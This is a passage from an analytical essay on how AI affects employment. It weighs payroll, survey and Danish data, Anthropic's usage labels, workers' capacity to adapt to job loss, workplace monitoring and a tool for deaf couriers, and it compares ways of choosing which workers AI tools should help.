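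The sample may be an even bigger problem. Large firms are overrepresented among ADP's clients, and the jobs in the sample are more exposed to AI than jobs nationally. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was only about 2 percent by 2024, and might have been zero, compared with 13 percent in ADP's payroll records over the same period. Tucker (2026) found patterns in the same direction in government administrative records, so the gap is probably not limited to ADP's clients, but 19 percent is not a reliable national estimate.

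### Danish workers who use chatbots

The American records show which jobs AI could affect, but not who uses it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) have data on both in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations that included accountants, journalists, programmers and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of each person's earnings and hours. They then compared chatbot users with similar people who didn't use chatbots, before and after the chatbots arrived, to see whether the users' earnings or hours had risen or fallen relative to the others'.

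One study found that two years after ChatGPT's release, the average effect of using chatbots on workers' earnings and hours was close to zero. It ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent in either direction. The result was the same for workers who used a chatbot every day and for those who reported large gains in productivity.

That is awkward for supporters of augmentation as well as for people who expected mass layoffs. In workplaces that encouraged chatbots, paid for them and trained people to use them, 19 percent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day, but these reported savings did not raise their pay. Since 85 percent of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks at work, presumably either employers got much of the benefit or workers exaggerated the savings.

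There were also early signs of the new tasks that Acemoglu and colleagues favor. About 8 percent of users had taken on new work because of chatbots, such as checking AI's output or writing rules for its use. The figure was about 17 percent where employers encouraged chatbot use. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed people's. Chatbots may explain little of that difference, because people often change jobs for better pay.

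Humlum and Vestergaard also found that young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI had declined in Denmark, as it had in the United States. But it hadn't declined any more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. If chatbots were replacing beginners, one would expect the workplaces that encouraged their use to be hiring fewer beginners.

This seriously challenges the simplest explanation of how AI affects young workers, that a firm gets a chatbot and stops hiring juniors, but it doesn't rule out an effect of AI on junior hiring. About 40 percent of workers had used chatbots at work even where the employer did nothing to promote them, so the comparison is between more and less AI use. A firm may also stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon, or because a competitor with better tools has taken its customers. Comparing adopters with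 everyone else would not reveal either effect.

The Danish records also stop in December 2024, when most people used AI by typing questions into a chat window. Since then, programs that carry out long tasks on their own have become common, and the American gap has widened. Repeating the Danish study with records from 2026 would be more useful than another measure of exposure.

### What a conversation labeled "augmentation" can show

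The American payroll study takes its usage labels from the Economic Index, Anthropic's regular reports on how people use Claude. Anthropic counts a conversation as automation if the user gives an instruction and leaves the rest to Claude ("translate this document"), or only sends the result back for changes. It counts a conversation as augmentation if the user and Claude work on the task together.

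Augmentation and automation are nearly even by this measure. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* reports 52 percent augmentation and 45 percent automation for November 2025. The trade site PPC Land reports 53 percent augmentation for February 2026.

Those figures cover conversations on Claude's own website and app. Companies can also build Claude into their software, where people are less involved. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77 percent of this business use was automation. The share later fell sharply, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how the workflows were classified. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes coding work as moving from collaborative chats to these more automated systems. The split on the website could therefore stay stable even with a large shift toward automation elsewhere.

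Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) shows that people typically go back and forth with Claude 13 times when they produce a blog post in a chat. In Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude work more independently, the typical session that produces a blog post contains a single instruction from a person, so the user has little involvement even though the requests are similar.

Even a genuinely collaborative conversation with AI doesn't show that a worker gained, because the label describes the conversation, not anyone's job. Neely mentions a company that decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now use AI to query its databases themselves. Agrawal and colleagues would say that AI augmented the executives by automating the analysts' work. Anthropic's data would include the executives' conversations but nothing about the analysts.

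Managers may fairly commonly use AI to do work they used to delegate. In Anthropic's June survey of about 9,700 Claude users, managers made up 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4 percent of Claude sessions. Anthropic thinks managers are using Claude for other kinds of work. Some of that must be work they used to do themselves, and some is probably work they used to give to somebody else.

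Anthropic matches a conversation to an occupation by its subject, so a conversation about bookkeeping counts toward bookkeepers even if the user is a shop owner who has never employed one. The label reflects how people with access to Claude handle bookkeeping tasks, and only indirectly how bookkeepers do. This also weakens the most encouraging result in the payroll study. The link between the label and young workers' employment remains, but its meaning is less clear.

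In the survey, people who used Claude in the most automated way were the most optimistic about their pay, job security and chances of finding another job. They were also more likely to think AI had made their skills more valuable. The respondents were regular Claude users, and only 12 percent were women. About 30 percent worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American workers. They were also predicting their own futures. Still, it makes sense that people who hand over drudgery and keep the result would feel good about it.

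Only 10 percent of them thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but more than a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60 percent chance of losing theirs. The payroll records suggest they were right to worry about juniors, though so far employers have been hiring fewer of them rather than dismissing them.

### More code, but how much more software?

Programmers have used AI more heavily than almost anyone, so their work should show whether faster individuals produce more of what customers want. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes (pull requests) per developer doubled, and the firm didn't reverse a larger share of them.

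That result is impressive, but developers told to double their output have a reason to split one change into two, and the number of proposals is weak evidence of whether the product got better. The low rate of reversals suggests that the firm hadn't filled its code with mistakes, though some mistakes may not have been noticed yet.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the bottleneck in software. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't rise to match. A 30 percent increase is still large for a workplace tool, but a programmer who judged AI by how much code it helped them write would greatly overestimate its benefit to users. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of value, since a company's internal software may have none.

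Anthropic's account of its own staff suggests that the bottleneck might be people's ability to keep up with what AI produces. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the company now produces more code per person, closes more sales per salesperson and processes more contracts. By August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even outside the technical teams, reading everything their agents produced would take employees half their working week, so they have started building tools to monitor the agents.

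This monitoring is new work in Acemoglu and colleagues' sense, and it gives an advantage to people who can tell good output from bad. Wilmers and colleagues report that hiring managers at Anthropic now put more weight on judgment and autonomy, and less on technical knowledge. Over the same period, junior positions have made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. Anthropic is a poor guide to the average employer, since it builds the technology and has been growing very quickly. A smaller share of junior hires also doesn't necessarily mean fewer of them. Still, the two changes together fit the American payroll records. If people who can check AI's work are what employers lack, a beginner who writes code quickly is worth less than before, even though AI has made that beginner faster.

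### Which claims these data can test

One of the three meanings of "augment everyone, automate no one" is that AI automates no task. That claim was already untenable, and by a rough estimate from the usage data, users handed the task over to Claude in nearly half of conversations on its website.

So far, the claim that AI displaces no worker holds up fairly well in data on people who were already employed. Danish chatbot users haven't lost hours or earnings, and young Americans in jobs exposed to AI aren't leaving them any faster. The claim is not literally true, because some people have lost jobs to AI, including at two of the companies Anthropic interviewed. It is also a weak claim, because it doesn't count people whom firms never hire.

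Payroll records are better suited to testing the claim that AI leaves no group worse off, since they can follow young people in exposed occupations as a group. In the United States, total employment at ages 22 to 25 has fallen by about 2 percent since late 2022, while employment in every older group has grown. Growth in less exposed jobs has therefore not fully made up for young workers' losses in exposed ones. If AI caused even part of the gap between young and older workers, this evidence counts against the claim. But the records don't include young people who applied for software jobs and didn't get them. Data on whether they found other work, and at what pay, would be better evidence on this claim than anything economists have measured so far.

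## Which workers are hurt most when the choice goes against them?

Payroll records show which groups of workers have fared worse, but not how much losing a job would harm each worker. Marketing managers and secretaries are about equally exposed to AI, which by one common estimate could do or speed up around 60 percent of the work in both jobs. But the manager probably has savings and has skills that many other employers want. The secretary is less likely to have either. If both jobs were automated, the manager might have a few anxious months, while the secretary might earn less for years.

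### Measuring who could cope

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, call this difference adaptive capacity, meaning a worker's means of coping with job loss. They score 356 occupations, which cover about 96 percent of American workers, on four measures:

- Savings, counted as the median worker's wealth without homes, cars and businesses, and after subtracting unsecured debts.
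- Transferable skills, or how closely an occupation's skills match those that other occupations need. Large and growing occupations count for more.
- Nearby employers, estimated from how many jobs there are per square mile where the occupation's workers live.
- Age. A larger share of workers aged 55 or over lowers the score.

They work out how far each occupation is above or below the average on each measure, weight the four results equally and rank the occupations. Secretaries score 14, which means the average secretary is better placed to cope than only 14 percent of American workers.

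| Occupation | Exposure to AI | Adaptive capacity (0 to 100) | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
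| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |

Most workers who are highly exposed to AI are fairly well placed to adapt if they lose their jobs, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. But 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of all workers in the study, are in occupations in the bottom quarter for that capacity. Women make up 86 percent of this group.

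The 6.1 million workers are in ten occupations, and more than four-fifths of them are general office clerks, secretaries or medical secretaries. The total depends a good deal on the cutoff. Receptionists and translators score just above it, and adding the five exposed occupations with the next-lowest scores would raise the total to about 7.6 million.

These workers are also spread across the country. Their share of employment is highest in college towns and state capitals such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. But in 90 percent of the urban areas in the study, the share is between 3.1 and 5.2 percent. Aid aimed at a few hard-hit towns, which might make sense after a factory closes, would miss most of the people at risk.

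A high score protects workers less than it seems to. Of the four measures, savings correlate most strongly with exposure (0.59), while the correlation for transferable skills is only 0.23. So exposed workers score well more because they have savings than because their skills transfer to other jobs. Savings give them more time to look for a job but may not lead to a better one. In one study that Manning and Aguirre cite, severance payments worth two months' earnings let people search for longer but didn't noticeably raise their next wage.

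The skills measure also ignores pay. Suppose a clerk could move into either of two equally large occupations. One requires skills 90 percent similar to the clerk's and is growing by 10 percent, while the other requires skills 50 percent similar and is shrinking by 20 percent. The clerk's transferability is about 73 percent, slightly above the simple average of 70, whether the growing occupation pays well or badly.

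Finally, the scores are averages for each occupation, so a software tester fresh out of college, with debts and no track record, gets the same 97 as a colleague with ten years' experience and a paid-off loan. The index treats only workers over 55 as vulnerable because of their age, so an occupation with many beginners looks more adaptable. Manning and Aguirre found mixed evidence on young workers and tried other versions of the index that account for them. Clerical occupations scored poorly in nearly all of these versions.

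### Women and richer countries

The UN's International Labour Organization finds the same concentration of women in exposed office work around the world. In a March 2026 brief, it counts 29 percent of female-dominated occupations as exposed to generative AI, compared with 16 percent of male-dominated ones. For the highest levels of automation risk, the figures are 16 percent and 3 percent. Women do much of the world's secretarial, reception and payroll work, while men are more common in construction and manual trades.

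Those figures count occupations, so a tiny occupation matters as much as a huge one. Counting people gives a smaller but still large gap. In May 2025, the ILO estimated that the jobs at highest risk of automation made up 9.6 percent of women's employment in high-income countries and 3.5 percent of men's. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) compares 138 countries and finds women more exposed than men in most of them. The largest exceptions are countries where many women still work in agriculture.

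Exposure also rises with a country's income. In its 2026 brief, the ILO estimates that 41 percent of jobs are exposed in high-income countries and 11 percent in low-income ones. Its 2025 estimate for high-income countries was 34 percent, and such a large increase in ten months is probably due more to how the researchers measured exposure than to changes in the jobs. *AI threatens jobs mainly in wealthy countries, World Bank report shows* (Kitson, 2026) gives the World Bank's estimate for rich economies as 14.2 percent, more than three times the rate in less developed countries. This is presumably lower than the ILO's estimate because it covers jobs that AI might automate, while the ILO also counts jobs that AI might change without automating.

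Where AI can do little of a country's work, fewer jobs are at risk of automation, but there is also little work for AI to augment. Workers may be hurt most in middle-income countries. In the Philippines, more than 40 percent of women's employment is exposed to AI, about as much as in Switzerland, but a laid-off office worker in Manila is likely to have much less saved than one in Zurich.

### What losing a job costs

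ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor*, an essay from a Washington think tank that favors faster innovation, accuses Acemoglu and colleagues of ignoring what happens to workers after they are displaced. It notes that about 66 percent of American workers displaced from long-held jobs were working again when the government surveyed them, as were 74.5 percent of those aged 25 to 54. Most of those who had found full-time jobs earned at least as much as before.

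The 66 percent reemployment rate matches the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2024), which covers 2.6 million people who lost jobs between 2021 and 2023. The bureau's *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026) reports a similar result two years later. These surveys show that laid-off workers do find work again, which Acemoglu and colleagues don't deny. They worry that cable installers' next jobs will make no use of what they know.

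The figure leaves out a lot, including what happened to the other third of displaced workers. In January 2026, 17 percent of the displaced men and 14.3 percent of the displaced women had left the labor force, so nearly a fifth of displaced workers were still looking for a job. Some of them probably just needed more time, because the survey counts someone who lost a job the month before the same as someone who lost one three years earlier. The figure therefore probably understates how many displaced workers eventually find work.

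In other respects it is too optimistic. It covers only employees who had held the job for at least three years, which excludes most beginners, all freelancers and everyone a firm decided not to hire. ITIF's point about pay excludes people who could find only part-time work. It also compares the new wage with the old one, when it would be better to compare it with what the person would now earn if they had kept the job.

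Studies that follow people for many years often find large losses after displacement. In a study included in Manning and Aguirre's review, Davis and von Wachter found that workers with long service could still be earning less 20 years after losing their jobs. Couch and Placzek found that older workers lost more than twice as much as younger ones. According to Farber, displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44.

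Younger workers recover better, but they may lose more in total because they live with the remaining loss for longer. Kletzer and Fairlie found that displaced young men earned 18.3 percent less at first and 9.1 percent less after five years. If the loss then stayed at 9.1 percent, a worker with a $40,000 salary would lose about $146,000 over 40 years, ignoring raises and interest. An older worker who lost 18 percent of a $50,000 salary for the last eight years of a career would lose more each year, but $72,000 in total.

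The evidence is mixed on whether displacement hurts educated workers more. Braga found that it cut the wages of people with bachelor's degrees by 20 percent and those of high school dropouts by only 3 percent, perhaps because graduates had more skills that were useful only to their old employer. Athey and colleagues, using Swedish data, found smaller losses among the better educated. Even if Braga is right, a percentage is a poor measure of hardship. Someone whose pay falls 3 percent, from $30,000 to $29,100, may have more trouble paying the rent than someone whose pay falls 20 percent, from $100,000 to $80,000.

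The job a displaced worker takes next seems to matter at least as much. Neffke and colleagues found that displaced workers who moved to more skilled jobs caught up within seven years to where they would have been without the displacement, while those who moved to less skilled jobs never caught up.

That is a bad sign for clerks if AI takes over clerical work everywhere at once. A secretary whose company goes bankrupt can look for the same job at another company, but if software has replaced her, other companies can buy the same software. The past studies mostly cover people who could look for similar jobs elsewhere. Hiring is also slower now than when the 66 percent were finding work. In the Economic Policy Institute's *Hiring rebounded in August, but long-term unemployment continued to rise* (2026), the economist Elise Gould warns that people without jobs are struggling to find them while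 people with jobs are staying where they are.

### Clerks, juniors and veterans

Automating clerical work is therefore the choice most likely to hurt workers who can't easily absorb the loss of a job. ITIF, however, cites surveys that found low job satisfaction among mail clerks, telemarketers and insurance policy clerks, and argues that these workers need machines to do more of the work so that they can move to better jobs. That is a good argument if the better jobs exist.

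Many displaced workers may not have another suitable job to move into. Manning and Aguirre imagine displaced clerks moving into child care, where AI can do little of the work. If enough clerks did, they would compete with existing child-care workers, who would then bear some of the harm from office automation. The harm also depends on how employers cut jobs. Where an occupation scores badly because many of its workers are near retirement, an office could shrink by not replacing those who leave. Current clerks would keep their jobs, but there would be no openings for new ones.

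Giving senior staff tools to do the work they used to hand to juniors mostly hurts people no firm has hired yet, and may partly explain the slowdown in hiring young Americans. The adaptive capacity index describes people who already have the job, so the high scores for financial analysts (99) and many computing occupations (nearly as high) don't mean that beginners in those fields are safe.

The closest evidence on how missing a first job affects workers comes from research on people who graduate in a recession. They can earn less for years afterwards. Employers start hiring beginners again when a recession ends, but if firms permanently needed fewer juniors, later graduates would face the same problem. Firms would eventually run short of senior staff, because senior staff start as juniors, but each firm can hope that another will train them.

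Tools that help novices do expert work hurt veterans, who may keep their jobs but lose much of their pay. In an extreme example, textile mills in early nineteenth-century Britain replaced skilled weavers with children and unmarried women who needed little training. Acemoglu and colleagues write that weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds within a few decades. Kogan and colleagues, cited by Manning and Aguirre, found much smaller losses. In their study, technologies that augment workers had almost no effect on younger workers' earnings but reduced those of older workers. The effects on the two groups differed by 1.7 percentage points.

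Older workers have spent longer learning the old way of doing the job and are less likely to retrain or move. Experienced translators, whose occupation has the highest exposure in the table, probably already face this problem.

But the novices matter too, and some of them may be former clerks. A tool that lets a laid-off medical secretary do some of a technician's work could be her best chance of moving up instead of down. Neffke and colleagues found that how laid-off workers fare depends on which way they move.

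### When the assistant is also the supervisor

An AI tool can make work worse without taking over any tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues describe Empowerment Companion, an assistant for cleaners that a start-up developed with a social enterprise employing people with disabilities in the Pacific Northwest. It reads the work order and prompts each cleaner through the tasks, repeating prompts if necessary. A cleaner who finds a stubborn grease stain can get advice on which product to use and a video showing how to use it. The tool also uses a camera to check that the work meets the contract, and sends the cleaner back if it doesn't.

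The three economists compare Empowerment Companion with Flex, the phone app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses some of its delivery drivers. They guess that the two use much the same technology, and attribute the difference to "intention rather than technology". Empowerment Companion is supposed to help cleaners work independently, while Flex is apparently meant to let Amazon control its drivers centrally. The economists don't know which design works better, or whether employers will decide that using Empowerment Companion like Flex would be more profitable.

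It is risky for a cleaner to rely on a manager's intentions, since managers can be replaced or change their minds. The camera that confirms a floor is clean also records every floor that isn't. That record could protect a cleaner from a false complaint or give the employer grounds for firing her. It would be more useful to know who can see the record, how long the company keeps it and whether the cleaner can challenge it, but Acemoglu and colleagues don't discuss these questions.

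In other cases, employers clearly intend to monitor workers. At the Colombian operations of Teleperformance, a large call-center company, AI has analyzed video from cameras in employees' homes. It logged people as idle if they went too long without touching the keyboard or mouse, and sent managers screenshots of anyone eating at their desk or looking at a phone. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite reporting on warehouse workers who skipped bathroom breaks for fear of losing their jobs, and research that links surveillance to worse mental health.

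Monitoring can lower pay as well. When managers can't see everything, they have a reason to pay well, because people with a good job don't want to risk it. Suppose slacking off is worth $20 to a worker and managers catch it one time in ten. Losing the job has to cost the worker at least $200 to deter slacking. If cameras catch it half the time, $40 is enough, and the firm can offer a worse job and get the same effort. Workers with few other offers have the most to fear from this, and they may well include the cleaners whom Empowerment Companion is meant to help.

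The ILO expects generative AI to affect the quality of jobs more widely than their number. It expects heavier workloads, closer monitoring and less autonomy, though it thinks well-designed tools could improve working conditions. If that is right, counting only lost jobs will leave out much of the harm.

### Couriers who could not phone ahead

A tool for deaf couriers in China shows that a simple use of AI can do a lot of good by removing one obstacle. Couriers often have to phone the customer to get through a gate or find the right building in a large complex. *Empowering Inclusive Work* (Chen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) studies deaf and hard-of-hearing couriers on one of the country's largest food-delivery platforms, which introduced a tool that makes these calls for them. The courier picks or types a message, such as a request for the door code, and a natural-sounding voice reads it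 to the customer.

Before the tool arrived, deaf couriers earned about 10 percent less per hour than others, as Chen and Hoffman explain in the Hoover Institution's *AI For Hearing-Impaired Workers* (2026). The platform paid everyone the same for each order, but deaf couriers were slower at the customer's door and got over 30 percent more bad ratings, each of which meant a fine. They made up for the lower hourly earnings by working longer hours. They were also much less likely to quit, possibly because they had fewer alternatives.

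Chen and colleagues compared how the two groups' results changed once the platform had introduced the tool.

| Gap between deaf and other couriers | Share of the gap that the tool closed |
|---|---|
| Seriously late deliveries | All |
| Speed at the customer's door | About three-quarters |
| Bad ratings | About two-thirds |
| Hourly pay | About one-third |

People with profound hearing loss gained most from the tool. Fast and slow couriers gained about equally, whereas the call-center assistants mainly helped weaker workers. The tool let deaf couriers use their own expertise without being held back by phone calls, rather than giving them their colleagues' expertise.

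The size of these effects is less certain than their direction, because other accounts of the research give different numbers. *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Work for Americans with Disabilities* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the pay gap fell from 8 percent to 3 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues write that the gap in ratings closed completely. *Running the City Without Sound* (Li, 2025) reports that deaf couriers went from 27 seconds slower than others at the delivery stage to 16.7 seconds slower, which closes well under half of the gap. At a delivery station Li visited in Shanghai, about a third of problems still needed a person to resolve them, usually a sign-language interpreter who phoned the customer.

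Other couriers could have lost orders. If total orders stay the same, every extra delivery by a deaf courier is one fewer for someone else. The published results only compare the two groups, so they can't show whether hearing couriers ended up with less work than they would have had otherwise.

Any loss to other couriers was almost certainly tiny. Li reports that Meituan, one of China's two main delivery platforms, has nearly 15,000 riders with disabilities, and that about 80 percent of them, or 12,000 people, have impaired hearing. If the tool lets each of those 12,000 deliver 10 percent more, and they work alongside 2 million other couriers, the others would lose about 0.06 percent of their orders. A courier who delivers 30 meals a day would lose roughly one every eight weeks.

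The small numbers that protect other couriers could be a problem for people with less common disabilities. The platform gained from the tool because it had many deaf couriers, who were already more profitable than average and became more so. Its main rival soon copied the tool. Hoffman thinks a tool for a rarer disability might not pay for itself, even if it would be worth building for the people it would allow to work.

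## How should one choose whom to augment?

A company that builds AI for workers will usually start with the most profitable tools, even where others would do more good. Economists have proposed other ways to choose, such as starting with the lowest-paid workers or with the work that too few people can do. Each is sensible, but they often lead to different tools.

### A clinic that can afford one tool

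Suppose a clinic employs 10 doctors on $200,000 a year, 30 nurses on $80,000 and 5 clerks on $40,000, and can buy one of two AI tools. Tool A lets nurses make diagnoses that only doctors make now. Nurses become more valuable and doctors less scarce, so each nurse gains $5,000 and each doctor loses $10,000. Tool B automates scheduling. Doctors have fewer unfilled appointments, so each gains $30,000, while the clerks lose half their pay.

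| | Each doctor | Each nurse | Each clerk | Total pay | Sum of changes in log income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | −$10,000 | +$5,000 | no change | +$50,000 | +1.31 |
| Tool B | +$30,000 | no change | −$20,000 | +$200,000 | −2.07 |
| Tool B, if doctors make good the clerks' loss | +$20,000 | no change | no change | +$200,000 | +0.95 |

In dollars, B is four times as good as A. The last column puts A first. It adds up the changes in the natural logarithm of each person's pay. For tool A, the sum is

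10 × ln(190/200) + 30 × ln(85/80) = −0.51 + 1.82 = 1.31

and for tool B it is

10 × ln(230/200) + 5 × ln(20/40) = 1.40 − 3.47 = −2.07

With logarithms, a 10 percent raise counts the same for a clerk as for a doctor, so the same dollar amount counts for more when the person has less. An extra $1,000 adds about 0.025 to the sum for a clerk and 0.005 for a doctor. The usual justification is that people spend their first dollars on rent and food, and later ones on things they would miss less. Korinek's lecture slides *Steering Technological Progress* (2020) use log incomes in the same way to compare technologies that favor workers with ones that favor owners of capital.

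### How much the weights matter

Nobody can prove that a dollar is worth exactly five times as much to a clerk as to a doctor, but A beats B as long as it is worth more than about 1.7 times as much. Above about 2.4 times, B does more harm than good. If the clinic kept log incomes but gave its doctors extra weight, perhaps because they are hard to replace, it would have to count each doctor as nearly three people before B came out ahead.

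The result depends much more on what happens to the clerks. If they found other work and lost 24 percent of their pay instead of half, B would roughly break even, but it would beat A only if they lost less than 2 percent. The clinic would probably learn more by finding out what other jobs its clerks could get, and what those jobs would pay, than by arguing over the exact weights.

If we add up log incomes, one clerk left with no income would outweigh any gain to everybody else, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A sensible fix is to count what each person would have to live on over several years, including benefits and the pay from their next job. The sum also leaves out the patients. If nurses using tool A missed cancers that doctors would have caught, the tool would be bad however much it raised nurses' pay.

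### Choosing the largest gain in output

The case for tool B is stronger than its score indicates, because the doctors could more than cover the clerks' loss. They could give the clerks $100,000 and the nurses $150,000 out of their $300,000 gain. The clerks would then lose nothing, the nurses would gain as much as they would from tool A, and each doctor would still be $5,000 ahead. Nobody would be worse off than with tool A, and the doctors would be better off.

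Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Steering Technological Progress*, prove a general version of this. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare and can move money freely between people should choose whichever technology produces the most, then share out the proceeds. So maximizing output is the right rule if the sharing actually happens. At the clinic, the doctors would have to hand over five-sixths of their gain, which few people do voluntarily.

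Korinek and Stiglitz find that a planner who cannot transfer money should usually give up some output. In one of their examples, machines and people divide up a fixed range of tasks. Output is highest when the share of tasks that machines do equals capital's share of the economy's resources, which we set here at 40 percent. A planner who maximizes a weighted sum of log incomes, with four-fifths of the weight on workers and one-fifth on owners of capital, would automate only about 30 percent of tasks. Output would be about 2 percent lower, but workers' total pay would be about 15 percent higher and owners' income about 28 percent lower.

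The two economists also split any change in technology into an equal percentage raise for everyone and a transfer between groups that adds up to zero. At the clinic, which has a payroll of $4.6 million, tool B is equivalent to a 4.3 percent raise for all 45 employees, followed by a transfer of about $213,000 from nurses and clerks to doctors. Tool A is equivalent to a 1.1 percent raise and a transfer of about $124,000, nearly all of it from doctors to nurses. B therefore moves more money between groups than A does, although most people would call A the redistributive choice.

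How much output to give up therefore depends on how likely the winners are to share their gains. In *Steering Technological Progress*, a later version of the paper, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that choosing technologies for their effect on workers does more good where social safety nets are less efficient.

### Raising low pay

If nobody will share the gains afterwards, one can favor tools that raise the pay of low earners. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, a planner who can't transfer money weights each group's change in earnings by how much an extra dollar is worth to that group, much as the clinic's log scores do. Korinek and Stiglitz add that low earners also gain when the things they buy get cheaper. A tool that cut costs at a clinic for poor families could therefore help low earners even if all its staff were well paid.

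Klinova and Korinek (2021), in *AI and Shared Prosperity*, offer seven questions for developers who know no economics. The first two are about which workers a tool will displace, which workers it will create work for, and where both groups live. The third is whether lower prices or better quality will bring in enough customers to need more staff. The next three cover suppliers, competitors, and businesses whose products people use along with the company's own. The last is how wages will settle once everyone has adjusted.

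Klinova and Korinek try the questions on customer service chatbots and on driverless vehicles that deliver groceries. Chatbots displace support staff in places such as the United States, India and the Philippines. The new jobs are for workers such as software engineers and product managers, who mostly need degrees and tend to work in a few cities. There are probably fewer of these jobs too, because one chatbot developer can serve many companies, and they expect inequality to rise.

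Delivery vehicles displace drivers, many of whom are gig workers without benefits. But someone still has to collect the groceries from the shelves and load them, which takes similar skills and may be safer. If households that used to do their own shopping switch to delivery, there could be more of these jobs than there were driving jobs. Both technologies automate work, but delivery vehicles are easier on low earners because the people who lose work could plausibly do the new work.

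However, tools chosen to help low-paid workers can end up hurting them. Korinek and Stiglitz describe ride-hailing platforms, which let drivers spend less time looking for passengers. Drivers' returns seem to have fallen because demand didn't grow as much as the supply of rides. Korinek and Stiglitz also give intelligent assistants as an example of technology that is good for workers, but they worry that people who follow an assistant's instructions all day may stop thinking for themselves and lose skills.

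Pay also leaves out job quality. Klinova and Korinek imagine AI replacing 1 million good jobs with 3.5 million that pay the same but are precarious or dehumanizing. By their measure, which tracks demand for labor, this would be a great success, but they admit it would be hard to defend as one.

The clerks are the lowest-paid people at the clinic, and neither tool helps them. An employer who took this criterion seriously would look for a third tool, perhaps one that helped clerks settle disputes with insurers.

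### Spreading the skills that pay best

Agrawal and colleagues propose that engineers "identify the skills that generate outsized income" and build machines that let many more people benefit from them. Few people have such skills, and those who do can usually best afford a loss. The proposal follows from the two-task model, in which a machine that does the rare task lets people who couldn't do that task take on the whole job.

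One of their examples is a British landscaper who wrote badly. His mentor used OpenAI's technology to turn his one-line note to a client into a polite, correctly punctuated email. He could already do the landscaping, but his writing had made it harder to get work. People who write for a living may lose pay to tools like this, but many more people are in the landscaper's position.

AI may spread well-paid skills even if no one aims for this. Agrawal and colleagues cite Michael Webb's finding that verbs common in machine-learning patents, such as "predict," "detect" and "classify," are also common in the tasks of fairly well-paid workers.

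Tool A follows this advice, since diagnosis is much of what a doctor's salary pays for. But high pay is an unreliable sign that someone can afford to lose it. A newly qualified doctor may have given up years of earnings and borrowed heavily to learn to diagnose, while a colleague near retirement recovered that cost long ago. And many people with rare skills earn only a moderate income, such as London's taxi drivers, who spent years learning the streets.

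Employers also have a self-interested reason to spread rare skills, because someone who is the only person able to do a job can bargain for high pay. Korinek and Stiglitz show that a firm may choose a less productive way of working because it makes staff easier to replace, and they suggest conveyor belts and standardized fast-food kitchens as possible examples. A planner who cared enough about workers would choose more specialized jobs, which is nearly the opposite of what Agrawal and colleagues recommend.

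I would not treat either piece of advice as a general rule; what matters is where the money goes.

 

At the clinic, the nurses gain more than the doctors lose, so tool A spreads an opportunity. If the doctors lost the same $10,000 but the nurses gained nothing, the tool would only move money from the doctors to the clinic's owners.

### Scarce staff and willing customers

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl find that thinly staffed tasks hold back output, which suggests helping more people to do those tasks. This doesn't settle which tool the clinic should buy, because either could relieve a shortage of doctors' time. Tool B would fill the doctors' empty appointments, and tool A would let nurses do part of the doctors' work. Tool B would raise the pay of people who are already well paid, while tool A would spread the gain more widely.

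A task may also have few workers because it doesn't need more. A clinic may have only one technician who repairs its X-ray machine, but if the machine rarely breaks, a tool that speeds up repairs will hardly help anyone. Relieving one shortage can also create another. If the nurses are already busy with injections and dressings, adding diagnosis to their work could leave patients waiting for a nurse instead of a doctor.

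Demand elasticity, which determined how many of the electricians kept their jobs, can also guide the choice. *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, an Institute for New Economic Thinking essay about Korinek and Stiglitz's research, lists four things to check about an innovation: whether it makes workers more productive, how much of its value goes to labor, how well off the affected workers already are, and how elastic demand is.

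An employer can easily misjudge elasticity, because one firm's customers respond more strongly to its prices than a whole market does. If the clinic cuts its fees and fills up with patients from the clinic across town, its own staff will keep their jobs, but the other clinic's staff may lose theirs. This is why Klinova and Korinek ask about competitors. A similar mistake is possible in their grocery example, because cheaper delivery would greatly increase delivery orders, but people would eat about as much as before.

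Favoring work with elastic demand also directs help to trades that are likely to cope anyway. Workers whose customers won't buy more would get no tools. That might protect their jobs for a while, but it wouldn't raise their pay.

### Asking the people who do the work

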